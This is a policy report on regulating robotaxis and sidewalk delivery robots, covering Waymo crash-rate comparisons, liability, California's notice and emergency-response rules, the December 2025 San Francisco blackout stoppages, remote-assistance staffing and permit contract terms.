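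Many of these were scrapes that an ordinary driver would never report. The three researchers read each company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. They judged 22% to be definitely or possibly reportable. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers compared that rate with police records for human drivers in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

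Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than the human rate. With only 64 Waymo crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75% because of chance, even if the human rate were known exactly. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

Waymo's own figures are more recent and cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, again without freeways. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. Its figures imply about 183 injury crashes over that distance, where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58.

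| Area | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–24 (IIHS) | Injury crashes to June 2026 (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | Not studied | 87% lower |
| All areas | 68% lower | 82% lower |

The studies count different crashes, so the columns won't necessarily match. Austin's IIHS figure comes from a small sample. The gap in San Francisco may partly reflect which human drivers each study used for comparison. IIHS used the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs, while Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human injury count to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

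Empty cars complicate injury comparisons because they have nobody inside to hurt, and nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines how much this matters across all the companies that file federal reports. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those with driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless cars with someone inside, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo's best evidence against this objection is that its cars are also in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, an outcome that depends much less on whether anyone is in the Waymo.

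Another objection is that new cars full of sensors should easily beat a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who think the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models. The reduction was almost as large as the one against all human-driven cars. The insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so an independent repeat would be welcome.

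A city might also prefer to compare robotaxis with professional drivers. A report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans did this for New York and put Waymo's rate of crashes with a serious injury or death at 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers. The newsletter Changing Lanes objects that a single incident makes up a third of the statistical case. If there were three incidents, random variation means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. The report therefore can't establish that Waymo is more dangerous, though ride-hail drivers are a sensible group to compare it with.

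Nobody can yet prove much about deaths. Waymo has driven more than 225 million miles but says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistical comparison. That distance would be enough only if there had been no deaths. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo car in the Phoenix area in September 2025, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car, whose driver fled. Waymo may bear no blame, but the death still counts in its figures, which include crashes regardless of fault, as the human benchmark does.

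The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than local human drivers is strong. Two teams using different methods found large reductions, and none of the objections seems big enough to account for them. The result applies to Waymo and can't be extended to a competitor that keeps its mileage secret.

These figures also show that SFCTA would have to replace its placeholders. Waymo's injury rate in Los Angeles is 86 per 100 million miles, above the limit of 75, although the benchmark for human drivers there is 249. In San Francisco the human benchmark is 671, about nine times the limit. Waymo counts cars in injury crashes and SFCTA counts injured people, so Waymo's rate would probably be higher on SFCTA's measure. SFCTA acknowledges that a real permit would need local rates.

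The limit on property damage is even less realistic. It appears to be based only on crashes reported to the police, while SFCTA's definition covers any impact that damages property. Infobae reports 797 crashes involving Waymo cars in six months. If the cars drove about 100 million miles in that time, which fits the company's recent growth, their crash rate would have been about six times the limit.

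### What a good average can hide

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards of combined figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures and traffic jams, according to Infobae. For example, the nearly 1,600 stoppages during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025 hardly affect a crash rate, because a car stopped in a junction for half an hour may not hit anything.

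SFCTA's framework counts stops, but it could also miss this failure. Waymo had driven about 53.5 million miles in San Francisco by the end of that month, so 1,600 stoppages come to about 3,000 per 100 million miles. Even if every one lasted more than two minutes, that is a quarter of the limit for the last stage. The limit on 15-minute stops would be reached only if about 700 of them lasted that long. To catch such an event, a permit needs a separate limit on how many cars may be stuck at the same time, such as 20 in the whole city.

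The average also combines very different kinds of crash. Waymo's cars are in 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. Usually another driver hits the Waymo from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Jang didn't find that driverless cars were standing still unusually often when hit from behind, a pattern that might have suggested they brake too abruptly.

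An average can also obscure the effect of a new software version. If an update doubled Waymo's injury rate, it would cause about three extra injury crashes over five million miles but raise the overall rate only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles. *Certified Control* argues that any change to the code invalidates the earlier mileage as statistical evidence. That is too strict for minor changes, but a regulator should ask for results by version. Waymo replies that dividing the miles by version makes each result less certain, and that it assesses every release separately before launch.

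Finally, good results in one setting may not apply in another. Waymo's crash figures exclude freeways, so no one could have used them to predict the trouble in construction zones that led the company to pause freeway service in May 2026.

### What is missing for sidewalk robots

Robotaxi companies at least share a common federal crash form, although they don't all complete it the same way. Jang found that Waymo enters "none" as the driver type for a driverless car, while Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. Regulators would overestimate the danger if they treated every tow as a sign of a severe crash. Only the self-driving car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was, probably because companies collect any car that can't resume driving by itself.

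The Robot Report's *Setting the rules for robots in public spaces* (2026) describes sidewalk robots moving from pilots into everyday service. But cities have no agreed definition of an incident involving these robots, and there is little public information on how far they travel. Los Angeles collects the distance of each delivery and could publish monthly totals without revealing anyone's route. Coco and Serve logged nearly 30,000 miles in Chicago in 2025. Even if no robot had seriously injured anyone in that distance, the rule of three would support only the claim that the rate was below about one serious injury per 10,000 miles.

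Delivery robots also have no obvious human benchmark, since a robot may replace a car, a bicycle or a person on foot, and police don't record how often pedestrians bump into each other. Miles are a poor measure of obstruction because a robot that waits on a kerb ramp for ten minutes adds none. Cities would also need to count deliveries, street crossings and hours spent on the footway.

Cities can start with events that are frequent enough to measure. Glendale, for example, could let each company begin with ten robots and count a ramp as blocked when any part of a robot stands on it for more than ten seconds. If the city set a limit of one blocked ramp per 1,000 deliveries, a company could show that it meets the limit by making 3,000 deliveries without blocking a ramp. At the pace Serve reported to the council, that would take about three months. The city would have to check the robots' location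 records against complaints and its own observations, because a company that missed blocked ramps would look better than one that reported them. Serious injuries would be too rare at that scale to give a useful rate, so the city should investigate each one before allowing more robots.

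## Who answers for the system

An official who investigates a serious injury will often find that several organisations could have prevented it. Suppose a delivery robot on a university path hits a woman from behind at dusk, and she falls and breaks her wrist. Two weeks earlier, the software supplier had changed how the robot detects people so that it would stop less often for shadows. The deploying company installed the update without testing it in poor light. When the robot paused, a remote assistant looked at a dim picture and told it the path was clear. The university had closed a wider path for building work, which pushed everybody onto this one. The service also needed a permit from the city, which had allowed evening deliveries after seeing only daytime trials.

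| Party | What it controls | What it may have to answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The robot's body, sensors, brakes and instructions | A defect in the robot |
| Software supplier | How the robot detects people, and when updates come out | A defect in an update, or a late repair |
| Deploying company | Routes, hours, maintenance, staffing and the decision to install an update | Careless operation and breaches of the permit |
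| Remote assistant | The answer to one request | Their own mistake, though the employer normally pays for it |
| Site operator | Paths, lighting, building work and access | Unsafe premises, or a known danger that it ignored |
| Approving body | Conditions, checks and the power to withdraw permission | The quality of its decision, though the law often shields public bodies from damages |

The supplier can say that the deploying company should have tested the update, and the deploying company can say that nobody warned it about dusk. It makes sense for the deploying company to answer first, because it chose the route and the hours, installed the update and hired the assistant. It can then try to recover the money from the supplier, since it has a contract with the supplier and the injured woman does not.

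### What the injured person has to prove

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes three legal routes to compensation. Under fault-based liability, a person hurt in a fall involving a robot must prove that somebody was careless and that this caused the fall. Under product liability, they must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the fall, but not that anyone was careless. Strict liability requires the least proof, because whoever runs a risky activity has to pay when it causes harm.

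The researchers invented an accident with a street-cleaning robot to show how difficult the first two routes can be. A colourful pushchair stands in front of a similarly coloured advertising banner while the adult looks at a shop window. The robot fails to recognise the pushchair and hits it, slightly injuring the baby.

This collision could have many causes. The supplier might have made the software ignore more doubtful detections because earlier versions avoided too many harmless objects and left areas dirty. The supplier might have been late to release a repair, or the robot's operator might have been late to install it. The remote supervisor might have been careless or been working from a badly designed screen. Somebody might have put stickers on the banner to confuse the robot's vision.

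An expert with the robot's logs might find that the pushchair was missing from the list of detected objects, although the raw sensor data looked normal. This would be good evidence that the robot didn't recognise the pushchair, but it wouldn't show why, or rule out that the pushchair had rolled into the robot because nobody had put the brake on. The company could reply that the same robot stops correctly in slightly different light. The expert might also be unable to examine the logs at all, since often only the manufacturer has them and the technical documents needed to interpret them.

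No court heard this case, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues chose situations without compulsory insurance, where the victim has the most to prove. The study therefore explains how a claim could fail, but doesn't measure how often claims fail. It concludes that the law should make proof easier for victims. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, partly does this. It treats software as a product and lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective.

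### The U-turn in San Bruno

The problem was simpler in traffic law, where there was nobody to punish even when the facts were clear. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, watched a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. They stopped the car and found nobody in the driver's seat. Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis* that the police department said it could not issue a ticket without a human driver.

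Under California law at the time, a ticket for a moving violation had to go to a licensed person and counted against that person's licence, as a DMV spokesman explained in the Los Angeles Times article *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*. The company that wrote the software was in practice responsible for the U-turn, but it could not be ticketed because it had no driving licence.

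Since 1 July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue the company a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The state DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the officer to record the alleged offence, the time and place and the number plate, and to confirm that the car was driving itself.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
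|---|---|---|
| Notice after a traffic stop | The officer leaves it with the car's documents or gives it to a company representative | At the stop |
| Notice without a traffic stop | The officer sends copies to the company and the DMV | 72 hours after the incident |
| Ordinary report | The company sends the notice or information about the incident to the DMV | 72 hours after receipt |
| Priority report, for dangerous driving | The company sends the notice to the DMV | 24 hours after receipt |

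The deadlines are less demanding than they sound. A company can meet the 72-hour deadline by passing the notice on to the DMV, without explaining what went wrong, although Covington describes the 72 hours as the time a company has to respond. If the DMV then asks for an explanation, the company must normally provide it within a "reasonable time", which the department can shorten if it suspects an imminent hazard. The 72 hours start when the company receives the notice, but the regulation doesn't specify when a company has received a paper notice left in an empty car.

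The notice carries no fine, but the DMV reviews the incident and decides what the company must correct. It can ask for video, sensor data, the software version and a list of all similar incidents. The list is more useful than a fine because other cars with the same software might make the same U-turn. If the company can't fix the problem or keeps breaking the law, the department can restrict or suspend its permit. It used such powers in November 2026, when it barred Waymo from the state's freeways, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

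In CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*, engineering professor Ahmed Banafa said the rules would force companies to do better. State senator Dave Cortese thought they might not change much in the short term. Both could be right, since the effect depends heavily on what the DMV does with the notices. It is unclear how many notices police have issued since July. A city can at least count the ones its own officers write and publish the total, along with the offences and any reply from the DMV.

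Cities will also get a more direct penalty in July 2028, when a state law will allow local fines of up to $10,000 if a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Neither measure is aimed at robots on footways, so permits for those robots should provide for their own notices, with a company address for receiving them and a deadline for the company's explanation.

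### Naming the responsible party in advance

Britain and Germany wrote their laws so that the police or an injured person can know beforehand who is responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires every authorised self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity". This is a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, that must ensure the vehicle keeps driving safely and legally. The company must have a good reputation, sound finances and the ability to do the job.

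If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, as in a robotaxi, the service also needs a licensed operator responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during the journey. The same company can hold both roles. After a U-turn like the one in San Bruno, the regulator could order a correction, fine the company or require it to compensate the people affected. A company that gives the regulator false safety information commits a crime, and the penalty is heavier if the matter involves a death or serious injury. These arrangements are still largely untested because they depend on detailed regulations that the government has aimed to have in place in the second half of 2027.

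A separate British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation. If an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then pursue whoever was at fault. The victim would avoid most of the argument about updates and suppliers but would still have to show that the vehicle caused the accident.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, assigns duties to a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely. When the vehicle signals that it cannot continue by itself, the supervisor must assess the manoeuvre it proposes and decide whether to allow it. If the vehicle stops in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers and take the necessary steps to protect traffic.

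The vehicle's registered keeper, which for a robotaxi would normally be the deploying company, must make sure somebody performs these duties. The keeper is also strictly liable for injuries, up to €10 million for an accident in autonomous mode. The manufacturer's duties include a risk assessment and training for the people involved.

Naming an individual makes it easier to find out who approved a particular manoeuvre. But the company may then blame a supervisor who could not see the scene clearly and had ten other cars waiting. Germany reduces this risk by keeping the company liable whatever the supervisor did. A council that requires a named supervisor for delivery robots should also name the company and keep it liable.

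### The people behind the screen

California sets stricter rules for remote drivers than for remote assistants, who only advise. The state's DMV requires a remote driver to have a state permit and to have held a driving licence for the previous three years. The driver may have at most one violation point, must not have caused a crash that injured someone, and must have no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten years. The company must also assess how tired its remote drivers might get.

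A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence, but the rules don't require it to be from California or even the United States. The company must train and certify assistants for each type of request they handle, and keep records of who can handle what. Assistants need no state permit and face no check of their driving history, and the rules don't require a fatigue assessment. Both groups must be able to immobilise the vehicle and follow instructions from emergency services.

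The California DMV originally proposed permits for assistants too, but dropped the idea after companies objected that assistants don't drive, and because permits would be a burden when staff often join and leave. The department's April 2026 announcement still suggested that both groups needed one. The distinction is reasonable for driving records, since an assistant doesn't need quick reactions at the wheel. It is harder to justify for fatigue, because a tired assistant could easily make a mistake like the one that sent a Waymo car past a school bus.

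The rules don't limit how many vehicles one person may support. A company only has to describe how it decides the number of assistants it needs. Cortese's Senate Bill 1246 originally included a limit, and he told CBS News that he wanted remote operators "to be at the right ratio". The version that passed the state senate still contained staffing standards. It also required both remote assistants and drivers to be in the United States and hold California licences, according to EIN Presswire's *Senator Dave Cortese’s SB 1246 Strengthening Oversight and Public Safety Standards*.

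Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) lists the main requirements, which cover the location and licensing of remote drivers, local technicians who attend incidents, and more reporting. They don't include a cap on vehicles per person, so that limit appears to have been dropped. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* also describes the location rule as applying to remote drivers. If the rule doesn't extend to assistants, it won't cover the people abroad who advise Waymo's cars.

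A cap on the number of cars per assistant would have helped less than its supporters might expect. If all 3,000 Waymo cars requested help at once and each request took two minutes, the company's 70 assistants would take about 84 minutes to reach the last car. A cap of 20 cars per assistant would require 150 assistants, and the last car would still wait 38 minutes. Moe and Andrews suggest in Issues in Science and Technology that governments could require either minimum staffing ratios or backup capacity for emergencies. A limit on waiting times, tested with simulated requests, would be better than a fixed ratio because it would also reward companies whose cars rarely need help.

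### What to put in the contract

An approving body can't rewrite the law on liability, but it can make many of these duties part of a contract or permit.

| Term | What it achieves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Named responsible person | Somebody with authority to stop the fleet | The person has the title but not the authority, or leaves |
| Insurance | Money for an injured person even if the company is small | The policy excludes remote operation, or the deductible is too high |
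| Indemnity | The company pays claims brought against the city or site | The company runs out of money, or the claim concerns the city's own negligence |
| Audit rights | Officials can check records that the company would not volunteer | Nobody has the time or skill to use them |
| Preserved logs | Evidence of what the robot detected and what staff told it | The company deletes the data before anyone complains |
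| Notice of changes | A chance to repeat tests before an update arrives | The company decides which changes are important enough to report |
| Termination | A way to end a service that nobody can fix | It doesn't compensate anyone for past harm |

During the site trials, an official can easily test the named person's authority by phoning to ask for one robot to be stopped, then all of them. If the person has to ask a manager first, the contract names the wrong person.

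Insurance and indemnity have to work together. An indemnity is only a promise to pay, so its value depends on the company's finances. Insurance provides money from outside the company, but a policy with a $250,000 deductible would pay nothing towards a $150,000 claim for a broken wrist. California accepts insurance, a bond or proof that the company can pay claims itself. A council dealing with a young robot company would be wise to insist on insurance, ask for the full policy and read the exclusions.

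The contract term that matters most to the injured woman is probably the one on logs. The California DMV requires a driverless car to record at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision, and the data must be kept for three years. Thirty seconds might not include the moment when a remote assistant gave bad advice. A rule triggered by collisions also wouldn't have preserved video of the robot on the kerb ramp in Pittsburgh, because the robot didn't hit anyone. A contract should require the company to save the video, the software version and all messages with remote staff as soon as anybody complains. Covering the ten minutes before and the ten minutes after the incident would be a reasonable start.

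State rules leave a similar gap on software changes. In California, a company with a deployment permit needs approval for seven kinds of change, such as new areas, new types of road or a top speed more than 15 mph higher, but a new software version isn't on the list. The California DMV also proposed that companies with testing permits report significant changes to their safety cases within ten business days. It withdrew the proposal after companies objected that it was unclear which changes would count and that reporting them all would be a burden.

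The objection is fair, since a company may change its software every few weeks. A contract can avoid the argument by listing the changes that matter at the site. For a delivery robot, these could include changes to how it detects people, where it waits, how fast it goes and what remote staff may tell it to do. That list would have covered the update before the woman's accident, and the university could have asked for an evening of tests.

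These duties also have to apply to companies that did not sign the contract, such as Starship at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. A site operator that has a contract only with a caterer should require each company in the chain to pass the same duties on to the next, and should reserve the right to demand logs directly from the last one.

Termination is the strongest threat, but a site that depends on a service may be reluctant to use it, even with an exit as easy as Glendale's. The company's duties to keep logs, maintain insurance for past incidents and pay claims should continue after the service ends. Otherwise, somebody who files a claim a year later may find that the robots, the company's local office and the evidence are gone.

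### How the approving body answers for its decision

The city in the example allowed evening deliveries without seeing an evening test. It may never have to pay the woman, but it should have to explain why it allowed them. Moe and Andrews recommend a single contact in city government for incidents, a public register of authorised deployments, and published permit conditions and incident data. Los Angeles already publishes its rules for delivery robots, but residents would also need to know which company has permission for their street.

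A written record of reasons should come first, because everything else depends on it. It should identify the software version and tests that officials relied on, the risks they accepted, the objections they rejected and the person who made the decision. A frank record might help somebody sue, as a city's lawyers may worry, but noting the missing evening test would also give officials a good reason to ask for one before anyone gets hurt. The record should also state that approval doesn't certify the robot as safe, so that the company can't use the permit as a defence.

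The register can be a simple web page. For each deployment, it should list the company that runs the machines, the number of machines, the permitted area and hours, the approval's conditions and expiry date, and a link to the reasons for the approval. It should also name the official responsible and a deputy to cover holidays. That official needs the power to demand records and suspend the service, because without it they could only forward residents' complaints.

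Appeal rules usually favour the company. If California's DMV refuses a company a permit, the company has 60 days to ask for a hearing and must receive the result within 30 days after the hearing ends. The deployment rules provide no similar hearing for a resident who thinks a permit allows too much. By contrast, San Francisco's rules for testing delivery robots let anyone appeal, and an appeal can delay even a harmless trial.

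A city could let anyone who lives, works or regularly travels on a route request a review within 30 days of the decision, or later if new evidence appears. Someone who had no part in the approval would conduct the review and publish an answer within a month. The robots could keep running in the meantime unless the request described a danger, such as a blocked ramp or a collision. They would then stay off that stretch until the reviewer had seen the logs.

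## Handling incidents, from the first call to the closed case

A reviewer can check only the robot logs that were saved at the time of an incident. The approving body and the company therefore need to agree on an incident procedure before the service opens, including who acts at each step and how quickly. The times below are proposals for a delivery robot or robotaxi in a town or city.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
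|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company's software, or anyone who calls | Remote staff know within one minute of an unplanned stop |
| Making the scene safe | Remote staff immobilise the machine, and people at the scene keep others away | Immediately |
| Reaching the company | A dispatcher, police officer or member of the site's staff | A person answers within 30 seconds |
| Moving the machine | Remote staff, or a company crew if it can't move by itself | 5 minutes, or 30 with a crew |
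| Preserving evidence | The company | As soon as anyone reports an incident |
| Notifying authorities | The company | One hour by phone for an injury or a blocked emergency vehicle, 24 hours in writing |
| Finding the cause | The company, then a reviewer chosen by the approving body | First account in 5 working days, full report in 30 days |
| Redress | The company or its insurer | A decision with reasons within 30 days of a claim |
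| Correction | The company, with a test that an official attends | Before the machines return to the same situation |
| Closure | A named official | Once the correction has worked in service |

Some of these steps overlap, since a company can save the video while its crew is on the way. The limits for moving the machine don't apply if it has touched someone. It should then stay where it is until a person at the scene has looked around and underneath it. In a hospital, the nearest nurse or porter will have to do this, so ward staff need to know how to stop the robot and push it aside.

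The 5- and 30-minute limits come from an early draft of California's Senate Bill 1246, the robotaxi law that takes effect in 2028. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) analyses the draft, which also required a technician at the scene within 10 minutes. Companies objected that some stretches of highway have more than 60 miles between exits and that the average commute in Los Angeles takes nearly 32 minutes. This is a good argument against a single statewide limit, but it is weaker in a place like Glendale, where 60 robots will work in a small area and the city could require each company to keep a crew there.

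### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it may go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was much smaller.

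The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood in the road waiting. Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Waymo's data show nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is roughly one long stoppage for every four dark signals crossed. The count may include several stops by the same car, though some accounts treat it as the number of cars.

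A San Francisco 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). SFCTA (2026) reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

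Officials urged residents to stay off the streets. Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to park and brought them back to its depots in waves. People had to retrieve 64 cars. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks moved 62, and first responders moved the other two. The disruption lasted overnight and into the next day.

The city then had trouble finding out what had happened. Nearly three weeks later, Waymo still hadn't said how many cars had stalled or given a timeline, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At a hearing on 2 March, Waymo apologised and took responsibility for the poor communication. It said it had updated the cars' software, improved staffing for major incidents and created a system for prioritising the most urgent problems. But it would not say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, or when it would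 have enough capacity for another emergency.

The fire and emergency management departments asked Waymo to connect its software to their warnings about areas to avoid. Waymo's representative couldn't commit to that at the hearing. A state law would require something similar four months later.

### Why cars that followed the rule blocked the streets

Human drivers at a dark signal decide for themselves when to go. Some go too early, and others hesitate and hold up the people behind for a few seconds, but they don't all need an answer from the same small group of people. Waymo's cars run the same software, so the power cut prompted many of them to send that kind of group the same request at about the same time, even though each request was reasonable on its own.

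The waiting cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, points out that staff may need to free some cars before others can move, which is difficult if they handle each car separately. An assistant who tells a boxed-in car to proceed spends two minutes on a car that cannot move.

Moe and Andrews write in Issues in Science and Technology that California's rules were largely designed around individual vehicles. They suggest treating a large fleet more like a telephone network. American regulators require communications companies to have backup power and to coordinate repairs after a disaster. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, wants regulators to go further and demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

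### How remote assistance fills up

Such a system can fail quickly when requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them. If *n* assistants each need *s* minutes per request, together they can answer *n*/*s* requests a minute. When *r* requests arrive per minute and *r* is larger than *n*/*s*, the number of cars waiting after *t* minutes is (*r* − *n*/*s*) × *t*.

If each request takes two minutes, Waymo's 70 or so assistants can answer 35 a minute. The table is based on a normal rate of 20 requests a minute and a surge that lasts 20 minutes. Waymo hasn't published its real request rates, so the figures are only illustrative.

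| Requests per minute | Cars waiting after 20 minutes | Wait for the next car | Time to clear the queue after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | None | None |
| 40 | 100 | 3 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 50 | 300 | 9 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 70 | 700 | 20 minutes | 47 minutes |

On a normal day the staff in this example are busy 57% of the time, so the company appears to have plenty of spare capacity. No problem is visible until requests exceed 35 a minute, and then the queue grows until the surge ends.

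A real queue would eventually stop growing, because a waiting car usually doesn't send new requests. But a jammed junction is harder to assess through a camera. If each request took three minutes instead of two, the same staff could answer only 23 a minute, and even 30 requests a minute would be too many.

The company could keep up with 70 requests a minute by having 140 people on duty. Alternatively, if 50 of those requests come from the power cut, software that avoids four-fifths of them would cut the total to 30, which the existing staff can handle. Waymo mainly chose the second approach, and now gives its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This is much cheaper than doubling the staff, but the requests were a safety check, so a city should ask how often cars have crashed or nearly crashed at dark signals since the change.

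The March draft of SB 1246 would have required one remote worker for every three robotaxis. Waymo would have needed 1,000 for its fleet, far more than any surge in the table requires.

A permit could set two cheaper conditions. It could require the company to reserve some staff for emergency services, because the surge in requests from cars also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline. It could also require an automatic cut-off. For example, once 20 cars have waited more than two minutes for a response, the company would stop accepting new trips in the area and direct every car that can still move to park off the main streets.

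### California's emergency rules

Since 1 July 2026, companies running driverless cars in California have had specific duties towards emergency services. Most come from a 2024 law, which FindLaw reproduces, and the California DMV adopted regulations to carry it out.

| Duty | What the company must do | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone line | Have a person answer within 30 seconds whenever its cars are on the road | How soon the car must move |
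| Voice link in the car | Connect a responder beside the car to a person within 30 seconds | Heavy goods vehicles are exempt |
| Remote control of the incident | Be able to immobilise the car, let a responder move it, or make it move as directed | What happens if the remote staff can't move it |
| Order to clear an area | Tell its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes | When the last car must be out |
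| Manual override | Give police and firefighters access and training | It applies only to cars that have an override |
| Response plan | Update its instructions for first responders every year | Whether crews have time to learn them |

The 53-minute call in December was more than 100 times as long as the new limit for answering. The limit applies only to answering, and San Francisco's deputy fire chief told the March hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a car even after firefighters get through to them.

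Under California law, an emergency official clears an area by sending a "geofencing message", which marks the area on the map and states how long cars must stay away. The company has two minutes to pass the order on to its fleet. The DMV says that cars inside must then leave and that no others may enter. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* (2026) describes the rule as a duty to clear vehicles within two minutes, but that limit applies to passing on the order. A company whose cars do not comply may face restrictions or a suspension.

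City officials who want to send such messages also have to give notice well before a big fire or other emergency, because the company then has 30 business days to provide the information needed to set up the connection.

The DMV can renew a permit or let a company expand its operating domain only if the company certifies that it meets the requirements for telephone lines, voice links and overrides. This gives companies a strong reason to comply, but the rule relies on their own word. Some design requirements, such as the voice link, might conflict with federal authority over vehicle equipment, according to Inside Global Tech.

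### What has happened since July

Three days after the rules took effect, heavy traffic following the Fourth of July fireworks stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco's Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Near the park, several robotaxis lined up behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that human drivers behind them gradually realised the cars weren't going to move.

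Waymo blamed extreme congestion. It also told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed and that it had worked closely with the city's emergency operations centre to resolve the problems (*Take me Waymo, I'm home*).

A geofencing message might not have helped. Once the roads were full, cars ordered to leave would have had nowhere to go. The law also defines an emergency as a sudden and unexpected occurrence, so a fireworks show planned months ahead does not qualify. And if the city gave notice on 1 July, when the duty began, a company could lawfully have taken until mid-August to set up the connection. For planned events, a city needs a separate agreement that keeps most robotaxis out of the area before the crowds arrive.

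A few weeks later, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transport secretary, asking that companies prove they can handle large crowds and changing traffic before they deploy, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). His letter said the cars had begun to struggle before the fireworks started, which suggests there was time to keep more of them away. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other big events, including World Cup matches.

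One bad night doesn't show that the rules have failed, since nobody has reported that a dispatcher waited an hour this time. There appear to be no public official figures on how quickly companies answer calls or pass on orders. Dispatch centres usually record the times of their own calls, so a city could publish each company's average and longest waits without asking anyone's permission. It could also make a few test calls each month, including some on holiday evenings.

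### The federal letter of 8 July

Four days after the fireworks, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the federal vehicle regulator NHTSA, wrote to driverless car developers. The agency had found a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond properly to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Crews in San Francisco and Austin had complained about such problems in March, according to *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026).

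The letter rejects the common excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". According to the letter, a car that can't deal with them has a "functional insufficiency", meaning its design isn't good enough for the job. A city can use the same argument when a company describes a fire hose across the road as an exceptional event.

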